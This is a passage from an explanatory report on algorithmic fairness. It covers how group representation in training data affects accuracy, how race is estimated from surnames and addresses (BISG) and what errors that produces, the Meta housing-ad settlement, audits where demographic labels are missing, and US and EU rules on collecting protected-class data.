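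Ceccon and colleagues then asked whether it is better to include a group with some wrong labels in the training data or leave it out. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences are well within the error bars, and only the difference for unmarried people (0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06) is clearly larger than them. At the least, including badly labelled people often did not reduce the gap, which is a problem for any plan to collect more records from the same source.

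These results support only limited conclusions. The models for the tabular data were simple, and every comparison had just two groups, one of them often an "Other" that lumps many people together. Income and employment also depend on much the same facts for most people, whereas accents differ in the sounds a speech recogniser has to interpret. The experiments therefore test the argument where it is probably weakest. Ceccon and colleagues urge readers not to use the findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, well-labelled data from a disadvantaged group for testing first, because training on it will often change little.

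### When a group's share matters

So a group's share of the data matters a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. Alloula and colleagues tried to find out why. They gave partly trained models a fixed number of further examples, with one group's share set at 11 levels from 0% to 100%. At each level they trained nine models, from three starting points and three random splits of the data. They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share. A slope of 0.05 means that accuracy on a group is about 5 percentage points higher when the group supplies all the further examples than when it supplies none.

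The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. These are some of the averages over the two groups in each comparison, for models in which every layer could change:

| Data | How the researchers split it | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white patients | −0.003 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
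| Skin lesions | Under or over 50 | 0.049 |
| Skin lesions | Women or men | 0.058 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 0.129 |
| Online comments | Mentions race or not | 0.037 |
| Online comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.094 |

Splitting the data at random gave slopes between −0.010 and 0.008, so slopes in that range are probably noise. By this standard, sex, race and age had little or no effect in the chest X-rays, but sex and age mattered in the skin images. The comments, which the model had to classify as toxic or not, are grouped by subject, so the groups don't directly show who wrote them.

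Three obvious factors did not consistently predict which groups gained most from extra examples across the datasets: how scarce a group was in the first round of training, how poorly the model initially did on it, and how lopsided its mix of positive and negative cases was. Scarcity did not significantly predict the gains in any of the three real datasets. Poor initial accuracy predicted them very well for online comments (a correlation of 0.93) and moderately for chest X-rays, but not for skin lesions, where there were only ten groups to compare.

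The latent separation hypothesis is an alternative explanation. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its representation, and the last layer uses this list to make the prediction. If X-rays of sick older patients and sick younger patients produce similar lists, what the last layer learns about one group will also work for the other. If the lists are different, the model has to learn about each group separately, so each group's share of the training data matters.

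In a toy experiment with handwritten digits, half of them red and half green, a model had to say whether each digit was odd or even. Training without one colour barely changed accuracy, because a digit has the same shape in either colour. Training without the low digits sharply reduced accuracy on them, since a model can't work out from a 7 that 3 is odd. Each group made up half of the original data and the model was initially equally accurate on all of them, so neither scarcity nor initial accuracy can explain the difference.

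To measure the separation, the researchers used the total variation distance. For any set of possible representations, one can ask how much more often one group falls into it than the other. The distance is the largest such difference, from 0 when the groups are indistinguishable to 1 when they never overlap. They compared people with the same label, so that a difference in how common the disease is would not count as separation. They then proved a limit on how much the mix can matter:

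change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × distance + change in overall accuracy

Suppose the distance between two groups is at most 0.02, and two training mixes give models whose overall accuracy differs by 0.01. Then accuracy on either group can differ by at most 0.05 between the two models. If the groups' representations nearly coincide, any last layer must treat them nearly alike, so each group's accuracy must stay close to overall accuracy. "Accuracy" here should mean balanced accuracy, which the researchers also used in their experiments. With ordinary accuracy, the difference for a group with an unusual disease rate could exceed 0.05.

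The theorem implies that changes in the mix do little harm to groups with similar representations, but it doesn't imply that they harm groups with different ones. In the digit experiment, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which gives a limit of at least 34 percentage points, too loose to rule out much. The theorem also assumes that the representation stays fixed while the last layer trains. The slopes in the experiments were small anyway under that condition, at most 0.020.

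The experiments support the broader hypothesis better than the theorem does. Groups with more distinct representations were more sensitive to the mix in all three real datasets, and this remained true when the researchers trained every layer or started from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. In one test, they forced a model to represent the groups more alike. The distance between the groups' representations fell by about 13%, and the accuracy slope dropped from 0.01 to 0.00. This was a direct intervention, but the original effect was tiny.

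On a limited budget, it makes sense to measure the distance between groups first, then balance the data on the attributes that separate them most. In two large radiology models, these were the view and the type of procedure. Balancing the data on them raised accuracy for the groups concerned by 2 to 3 points, while balancing on sex or race had little effect. The measurement requires a record of who belongs to which group. It also tends to come out too high in small samples, which is a problem because small groups are the ones people worry about. A coarse split such as white and non-white may show no separation even if a group within one of the two categories is distinct.

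### Is bias a data problem?

In 2020, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's ethical AI team, argued publicly about how much of this bias comes from data. The dispute began after PULSE, a program that turns blurry pictures of faces into sharp ones, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a portrait of a white man. *Representing the Underrepresented*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes LeCun's position that models are not biased until they learn from biased data, and that people can fix biased datasets.

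PULSE itself supports LeCun's view that data explains most bias. It relied on an image generator whose training photographs apparently lacked diversity, and the same method would presumably produce different faces if it had learned from photographs taken in Ghana. The experiments with flipped labels also support his view, because wrong labels are a fault in the data and did more damage than anything else that Ceccon and colleagues tried. One can therefore agree with LeCun and still doubt that missing people explain most bias.

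The claim that bias comes only from the data is weak, and Sara Hooker argued against it in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021). Developers also choose the type of model, how long to train it and how far to compress it, and these choices affect which people the model gets wrong. Compression can reduce average accuracy only slightly but reduce accuracy on rare cases a lot. Hooker also worried that blaming the data lets the people who design models avoid responsibility.

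Several results support her view. Sagawa and colleagues greatly raised worst-group accuracy by changing only the training method. In the census data without women, the equal opportunity gap was 0.21 for logistic regression and 0.30 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Without unmarried people, it was 0.29 for logistic regression and 0.16 for the random forest, so neither model was consistently fairer. As LeCun could point out, the data still had a gap whose effects the method made better or worse, but a developer who can't collect more data will care more about what the method can do.

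Gebru objected on different grounds. She argued that bias in AI stems from wider social disparities, and that removing it means addressing those disparities throughout the field, including among the people who build the systems. Her argument is strongest for decisions that people make before there is any dataset to correct. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of speech recognition research, makes this argument about design choices that treat standard American English as the norm. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 tests developers had reported for their speech recognisers took any account of different accents. The American health systems that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs also made a choice that more spending data could not have corrected.

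## When group membership is not recorded

A model can favor one group over another even if it never receives race or sex, because one group may have the recorded details that lead to a good output far more often. Developers often leave these attributes out in the belief that a model cannot discriminate by something it never receives, an approach called fairness through unawareness. The approach does rule out one kind of discrimination, since a model without a race field gives the same output to any two people whose other recorded details match.

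*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender that serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Everyone in one has a high income, everyone in the other has a low income, and the lender approves only people with high incomes. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B without any record of race.

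Whether this gap is unfair depends on how well income predicts repayment, but the lender can't investigate because its files show only 100 approvals and 100 rejections. A model can also pick up real prejudice this way. If loan officers used to reject members of group B, a model trained on their decisions can learn to penalise the poor neighbourhood. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) points out that many of the disparities documented in hiring, advertising, health care and criminal justice came from algorithms that were supposedly blind to the protected class.

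### The case for leaving the attribute out

One of the best arguments for leaving the attribute out is about principle and doesn't depend on blind models treating groups equally. Under what lawyers call anti-classification, any difference in treatment based on a protected attribute is discriminatory, as Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) explain in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*. Someone who holds this view would object to separate cutoffs for two groups of borrowers even if the cutoffs reduced errors in both.

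Another argument against recording group membership is that a list of people by race, disability or sexual orientation can leak, or a later owner can use it for something else. Kallus and colleagues note that some patients won't tell a health plan their race because they fear discrimination. For a person with a stigmatised condition, a leak could easily do more harm than a slightly less accurate model.

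Unawareness also works better where proxies are weak, as they were for race in the criminal justice records that Ceccon and colleagues studied.

These are good arguments against giving the attribute to a model or to the people who make decisions. They are weaker against keeping it in a separate file that only auditors can open, since an auditor's knowledge of an applicant's race can't affect a decision already made. But the safety argument still applies to that file. US lenders are also generally not allowed to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages. Auditors who lack the attribute usually estimate it.

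### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of research on health care. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname divide among racial groups, then adjusts them for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

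P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (the same product added up over all groups)

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of all members of group A and 0.01% of all members of group B, so it is twice as likely for group A. Then

P(A | surname, area) = 0.6 × 0.0002 / (0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.4 × 0.0001) = 0.00012 / 0.00016 = 0.75

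If members of group A are twice as likely as members of group B to live in a neighbourhood, and group A has four times as many people nationally, the neighbourhood has eight members of group A for every member of group B, not two.

The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near one another. A common extension, BIFSG, adds first names and assumes they are also independent of surname and neighbourhood within each group.

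Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They assigned each voter to the most likely group, which was correct for 81% of voters. The table breaks down the counts by reported race.

| Reported race | Voters | Labelled correctly | Wrongly labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | n/a |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
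| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

The overall figure looks good mainly because most of the voters are white. Nearly a third of Black voters, about 140,000 people, would count as white in an audit that used these labels.

In a larger test from November 2026, *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) applied BIFSG to more than 38 million voters in the six states whose voter files record race. The method was right for 78% of Black women and 76% of Black men. These rates are higher than in the North Carolina study, probably in part because Dasanaike used census blocks, which are much smaller than ZIP codes. But the method was right for only 55.2% of Asian women, compared with 64.8% of Asian men, and for 79.0% of Hispanic women, compared with 85.8% of Hispanic men.

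Marriage explains much of the difference between the sexes. When an Asian woman takes a white husband's surname, the method treats his name as evidence about her race. About 13% of the Asian women in the files shared a surname with a partner of another race. Excluding them reduces the difference between Asian men and women from 9.6 to 4.9 points. North Carolina's files also contain earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and now shared one with a partner of another race, BIFSG classified 10.9% correctly using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one.

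These errors don't average out, because the women the method mislabels differ from other women in their group. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. Estimates from surnames miss many of the women with white partners, so they make Asian women look more Democratic than they are. A loan audit would have the same problem if interracial marriage were correlated with approval rates.

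The bias is worst where the group is small. Dasanaike predicts that married surnames shift the estimated Democratic share of Asian women by 0.9 points in California but by 3.0 to 4.1 points in Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia, where more of these women marry men of another race.

Adding a second proxy can make inference less accurate for some people. Married women in Lebanon keep their own surname, but the state moves their registration to their husband's home district. For women registered under another religious sect, a method that combined name and district identified their own sect 29.4% of the time, compared with 52.0% using the name alone.

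### Likeliest group or weighted average

An auditor who has the probability that each applicant belongs to each group can use these probabilities in two ways. The simpler way is to assign each person to their most likely group, often dropping anyone whose highest probability falls below a threshold. The other is to divide each person between the groups in proportion to the probabilities. An approved applicant with a 0.75 probability of being in group A and a 0.25 probability of being in group B then counts as three quarters of an approval for group A and one quarter for group B.

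Chen and colleagues worked out when each estimate is wrong. The table uses their two neighbourhoods, with the neighbourhood as the only proxy. The first two policies come from their paper, and the third reverses the second so that members of group A do better than their neighbours.

| Lending policy | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
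| Rich area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Rich area: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poor area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

When people are assigned to their most likely group, the comparison between races becomes a comparison between neighbourhoods. Under the first policy, the 30 members of group B in the rich area count as successful members of group A, and the 30 members of group A in the poor area count as rejected members of group B. The estimated gap is then 100 percentage points, two and a half times the true gap.

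The weighted estimate is exactly right under the first policy because neighbours get the same decision whatever their group. In general, its error depends only on how differently the lender treats people who share the same proxies:

error in a group's approval rate = −(average covariance, within each proxy value, between membership and approval) / (the group's share of applicants)

Under the third policy, members of group A are 10 percentage points more likely to get a loan than their neighbours from group B. The covariance in each area is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021, and group A makes up half of the applicants, so the estimate for group A is 0.021 / 0.5 = 4.2 points too low. The estimate for group B is 4.2 points too high, so the estimated gap is 21.6 points instead of 30. The more a lender favours one group over otherwise similar neighbours from another, the more the weighted estimate understates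 the gap, which is awkward for a tool meant to detect discrimination.

Chen and colleagues found both errors using about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. When they estimated race from location alone, the likeliest-group method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the likeliest-group method's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, this method could overstate or understate the gap.

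Estimating race can therefore overstate the gap for one group and understate it for another in the same audit. Xin and colleagues matched their North Carolina voters to car insurance prices for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Based on reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters, and Asian voters $2.04 higher. With estimated race, the gap for Black voters grew to $3.42 and the gap for Asian voters shrank to $1.77.

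White voters mislabelled as minority voters pull the average for every minority group towards the white average. This alone would have cut the Black gap to $1.71. But a method that uses location is more likely to recognise Black voters in mostly Black areas. If prices are higher there, the voters it labels Black will face higher prices than Black voters as a whole, which would widen the measured gap.

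*STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voter data, but it also cites research on small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%. A proxy's overall accuracy is therefore not a reliable indicator of how accurately it measures the gap.

### One dataset, several possible gaps

A better formula can't fully solve this problem, because the data don't contain the answer. Take 100 applicants who all share the surname and neighbourhood from the BISG example, so that 75 belong to group A and 25 to group B. The lender approves 60 of them. Here are three possibilities:

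| Approved from A | Approved from B | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| 45 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 35 of 75 | 25 of 25 | 47% | 100% | −53 points |

The lender's file and the census figures would look the same whether the lender rejected everybody in group B, treated the groups equally, or approved everybody in group B. A million applicants in the same proportions would not rule out any of these possibilities.

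Kallus and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. For each combination of surname and area, an auditor wants to fill in four numbers: approved and rejected applicants in each of two groups. The data supply only three independent facts, namely the total, the number approved and the number in group A. The gap is therefore unidentifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would fit more than one value. The auditor can still work out limits:

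most approvals A can have = the smaller of (all approvals, members of A)

fewest approvals A can have = the larger of (0, all approvals + members of A − all applicants)

In the example, these are 60 and 35. Repeating this for every combination of proxies and adding up the results gives the narrowest range the data allow. For the second lending policy above, where the true gap was 10 points, the range runs from −14 to 94.

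The range narrows to a single value if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision, as with the lender that approved everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one. It also narrows to a single value if the auditor assumes that group and decision are unrelated among people with the same proxies. The weighted estimate is correct under that assumption, but the auditor is then assuming that the lender treats similar neighbours alike, which is often what the auditor wanted to find out.

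Kallus and colleagues computed ranges for the gap in 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. Their data had no surnames, so full BISG would probably do better. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were narrow.

Asking a sample of people which group they belong to often works better than refining the proxy. If 400 randomly chosen applicants from the example reported their group, and both groups had a true approval rate of 60%, the standard error of the measured gap would be about 5.7 points, while the range from proxies alone is 133 points wide. The survey only works if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

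### Estimated race in the settlement with Meta

Chien and colleagues reviewed 15 American legal actions over algorithmic discrimination and listed missing group information among the five problems on which investigators most need help from researchers. In one of these actions, the US government accused Meta in June 2022 of showing housing adverts in a discriminatory way, and the two sides settled. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to build a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees these adverts. The system Meta deployed used estimated race.

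Meta's user database contains neither reported nor estimated race, so Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) names BISG as the basis for the new system. The system compares each group's share of an advert's views with the share it should have. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the measure, which the settlement calls variance:

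variance = ½ × (sum over groups of |expected share − actual share|)

A group's expected share is its share of all advert views over the past 30 days among people eligible to see this advert. If two groups are each expected to get 50% of the views but get 40% and 60%, the variance is 10%. When a group gets less than its expected share, the system changes the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf so that the advert wins more auctions to be shown to that group.

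The settlement required 81.0% of adverts with more than 1,000 views to have a variance of at most 10% by estimated race. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed as reviewer with the government's consent, confirmed in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta reached 85.5% between May and August 2024.

Guidehouse also found that the results depended on the BISG threshold. Meta assigns a person to a group at a probability of 50%. In simulated data, a threshold of 60% gave a lower average variance, and so a smaller measured disparity, although the same people saw the same adverts. The random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy barely changed the average over all simulated adverts, but the variance of one advert ranged from 3% to 14% across 30 runs on the same data.

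No one in this process compared the estimates with people's actual race. If BISG makes errors for Meta's users similar to those it made in North Carolina, it classifies many Black users as white. An advert could then reach the right share of "estimated Black" users and still miss Black people with common surnames who live in mostly white areas.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same adverts with and without it. The system reduced variance, but each person reached cost more, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement also counts views instead of people, so showing an advert to the same users again can improve the score. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost less. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

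### When some people's labels are missing

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025, later revised) studied whether an audit's conclusion changes when some demographic labels are missing. It used data from a US census survey for four tasks, such as predicting income or employment. Combining the four tasks with 28 ways of dividing the data and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run) gave 560 audit runs.

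Each audit compared five ways of training a model and recommended one. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels in ten patterns and checked whether the recommendation changed. It changed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. But when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time.

More missing labels did lead to more changes, from 20.1% with a fifth of the labels hidden to 60.2% with all of them hidden. The last figure is misleading because, without any labels, three of the five methods produce the same model, and the audit's choice among them was alphabetical. Counting identical models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%.

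The study is good evidence that a changed recommendation doesn't by itself show that missing labels did any damage, but it is weak evidence that missing labels are harmless. The comparison is very lenient, because the audit's recommendation changes in more than half of its reruns. An organisation should worry about that instability before the missing labels. The two figures also aren't fully comparable, because each rerun drew different rows from the data while the hidden-label runs kept the same rows. Tomar acknowledges that a rerun on fixed rows could change the result for some patterns.

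The design also leaves out the main harm from missing labels, which is that they can make the gaps between groups hard to measure. Tomar hid labels only from the training methods and always used the complete set to measure the gaps and choose the best method. An auditor with only 20% of the labels would have to measure the gaps with those. In the toy loan data, the measured gap vanished when the two misjudged Black applicants left the group question blank.

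Tomar proposes a disclosure standard of nine items for every audit report:

| Question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every method it could have recommended; the rule for choosing, including tie-breaks and tolerated loss of accuracy; which methods gave identical predictions |
| How much is the comparison worth? | How often the result changes in a rerun with complete labels; how many labels were available; whether labels were missing at random or mostly for some groups |
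| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex together; accuracy for the worst-off group; which group that is and how often it changes between runs |

One of the five methods, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates, shows why these items matter. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made some measure worse for combinations of the two. Two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed did the same in 55.0% of such cases. Among the versions of the method accurate enough for the audit to recommend, the rate was 61.7%, too close to 55.0% to distinguish. The method's clearer fault was that it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off group, so it made groups more equal largely by making predictions less accurate for everyone.

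The standard would be easy to adopt where labels exist, though Tomar hasn't yet tested it with regulators or other readers. It is less useful to organisations without labels, which cannot fill in the last row. It also has no item for estimated labels. An audit based on BISG should state the threshold, the method's accuracy for each group and the range of gaps consistent with the data.

### Training without group labels

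Some methods are designed to protect groups that the developer can't identify. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a badly served group must be among the examples with high loss. They were also concerned that users who get poor results may leave, which shrinks their group's share of the next training set and makes the next model worse for those who remain.

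A simple version of their approach minimises the average loss on the worst tenth of the examples. No other tenth can have a higher average loss, so this number is an upper limit for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the data, whoever belongs to it. The version in the paper is smoother:

choose the model and a cutoff η that minimise C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η

Examples with a loss below η get no weight, and examples above it get more weight the higher their loss. The developer sets C based on the size of the smallest group that needs protection, and a smaller group needs a larger C. In a test with a text autocomplete system, the method improved satisfaction among minority users.

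The guarantee can be too loose to help. In the blood test example with a 10% minority, a cutoff of 10 misclassifies 1.5% of all patients, all in the minority, so the worst tenth has an error rate of 15%. Group DRO's cutoff of 8.5 gives both groups the same error rate but raises the overall rate to 7.5%, so the worst tenth has an error rate of 75%. If the loss counts errors, the method without labels therefore keeps the cutoff at 10, as ordinary training does.

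High loss can also come from wrong labels or from cases that nobody could predict, and the method gives those examples extra weight as well. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to avoid this by training a second model, the adversary, alongside the first. The adversary gives each example a score based on its features and label, which sets the weight:

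weight = 1 + n × (the example's score / the total of all n scores)

The adversary is trained to raise the first model's weighted loss, which the first model is trained to lower. Because the adversary is a fairly simple model, it has to find regions of the data where errors are common and can't easily single out isolated mistakes. For the same reason, it can miss a group whose recorded features resemble everyone else's.

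Neither method can detect a harm that doesn't raise the loss. The models that American health systems used to predict cost, as a stand-in for need, were equally accurate for Black and white patients, so extra weight on the errors would not have revealed the problem. A developer also needs group labels to find out whether either method has worked. Lahoti and colleagues trained their models without race and sex but used those labels to measure the results.

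## The law and the dispute over collecting protected-class data

US lenders ask mortgage applicants about their ethnicity, race and sex, but federal rules generally bar them from asking car loan applicants the same questions. The ban makes it harder for lenders to discriminate on purpose, but it also makes it harder for anyone to find out whether they discriminate.

### What American lenders and employers record

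Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bans lenders from asking applicants about race, with some exceptions. A lender may ask for a self-test, a study of its own compliance with the Act. Congress added incentives for these tests in 1996.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders above a certain size to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex. Since 1990, lenders have reported this information along with the decision on each application. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record a guess based on their appearance or surname.

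Private employers with at least 100 workers have long had to send the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination, yearly counts of their staff by sex, race and ethnicity within broad job categories. These counts cover only people who were hired, so they can't show how a hiring model treated the applicants it rejected.

### The CFPB's 2026 rules on credit

Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, removed the test and added a statement that the Act does not provide for it. A lender still breaks the law if it intentionally discriminates, even through a proxy or a rule that appears neutral.

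The legal dispute is over whether the credit law's wording allows disparate-impact claims. The law prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws whose wording refers to effects. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The CFPB found no wording about effects in the credit law.

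Opponents of the CFPB's position, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 public comments, cite a 1976 report in which senators explained that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Regulators had followed that report for about 50 years. The opponents also have a good textual argument, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and, like the credit law, doesn't mention effects. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that the credit law has no such exemption.

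The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have accepted such claims, with little discussion of the Act's text, and two more have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits seek to overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington in May. The plaintiffs include a business that helps lenders find and reduce bias in their credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks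 the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Another CFPB rule, published on 1 May, narrows the demographic reporting that Congress ordered for small business loans in 2010. It changes which lenders and loans are covered, which businesses count as small, and which data lenders must record, according to the agency's summary in *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (congress.wiki, 2026). The CFPB set a compliance date of 1 January 2028. Business owners may refuse to answer, and the statute requires lenders, where feasible, to keep the answers from the staff who decide on the loan.

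The result is a patchwork:

| Decision | Does the organisation record race? | Can unjustified effects alone break federal law? |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Yes, for each applicant | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Car loan or credit card | Generally no | Not under the CFPB's rule, which two lawsuits dispute |
| Small business loan | At covered lenders, from 2028 | Not under the CFPB's rule, which two lawsuits dispute |
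| Hiring | Workforce totals at larger employers | Yes, under title VII of the Civil Rights Act |

A borrower who suspects discrimination in a car loan or credit card decision has to prove intent from files that don't record race, and because federal regulators won't pursue disparities, the lender has less reason to look for them. Even where disparate impact remains illegal, federal enforcement is likely to be weak, because a 2025 executive order made it US policy to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible".

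The change may affect lenders' legal risk more than their behaviour. Some state laws also recognise disparate impact, and private plaintiffs can still sue under the Fair Housing Act. A few commenters who supported the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using proxies to estimate the make-up of their applicant pools, since other laws still give lenders reason to do so. The CFPB was more worried that fear of liability would lead lenders to consider race when writing their policies. Opponents pointed out that its proposal gave no example of a lender doing this.

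### Special categories of data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing, which includes collecting and using, "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European bank can therefore compare its decisions for men and women fairly easily, but it needs an exception to compare them by ethnicity or disability.

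Guessing a person's ethnicity from their surname may not avoid the restriction. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data that reveals sexual orientation only indirectly, such as a partner's name, can also fall within the special categories.

The AI Act, meanwhile, requires some companies to look for the very disparities that this restriction makes hard to see. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Besides using sufficiently representative data, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must:

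- examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance, and work out how to address them

The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for processing special categories of data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. One example in the regulation is a public authority that uses a risk-scoring tool to assess permit applications.

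For all of them the processing must be exceptional and "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping this strict standard, as the National Law Review reported. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
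- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data was not enough.

An auditor can probably meet the first condition in many cases, because synthetic records can't show how a model treated real applicants. Deletion is more awkward, because a model's errors can change as its users change, and an organisation that has deleted its ethnicity data must ask people for it again before it can check. Article 4a also doesn't require anyone to answer, so a company with no ethnicity data still has to persuade people to provide it.

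The permission in Article 4a took effect well before the duty in Article 10 will. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, places Article 4a among the general provisions, which already apply. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For systems outside the high-risk category, Article 4a creates no obligation to look for bias.

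### Finding disparities with and without the data

The main argument for collection is that nobody can find or prove a disparity without knowing who belongs to which group. For example, the 1990 reports on American mortgages showed that lenders turned down Black and Hispanic applicants more than twice as often as white ones. Lenders objected that the reports left out credit history and debts, so economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected these and other details for about 3,000 applications in their area. These details accounted for more than half of the gap, but a substantial part remained.

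Other economists disputed that study for years, partly over errors in the data. Recording race let both sides argue from evidence, but it did not settle whether the lenders had discriminated. In a similar dispute over car loans, both sides would have had to start from error-prone estimates of each borrower's race.

Disparities can sometimes be found without such records, however. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 made-up CVs, so they didn't need a record of any real applicant's race. CVs with typically white names got about 50% more calls back than similar CVs with typically Black names.

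This method works because employers see a name and react to it. It is much less useful for a credit model that receives neither name nor race, since changing a made-up applicant's race changes nothing in the file. The harm there comes through proxies, and measuring it requires knowing the real applicants' groups.

### Misuse and imposed categories

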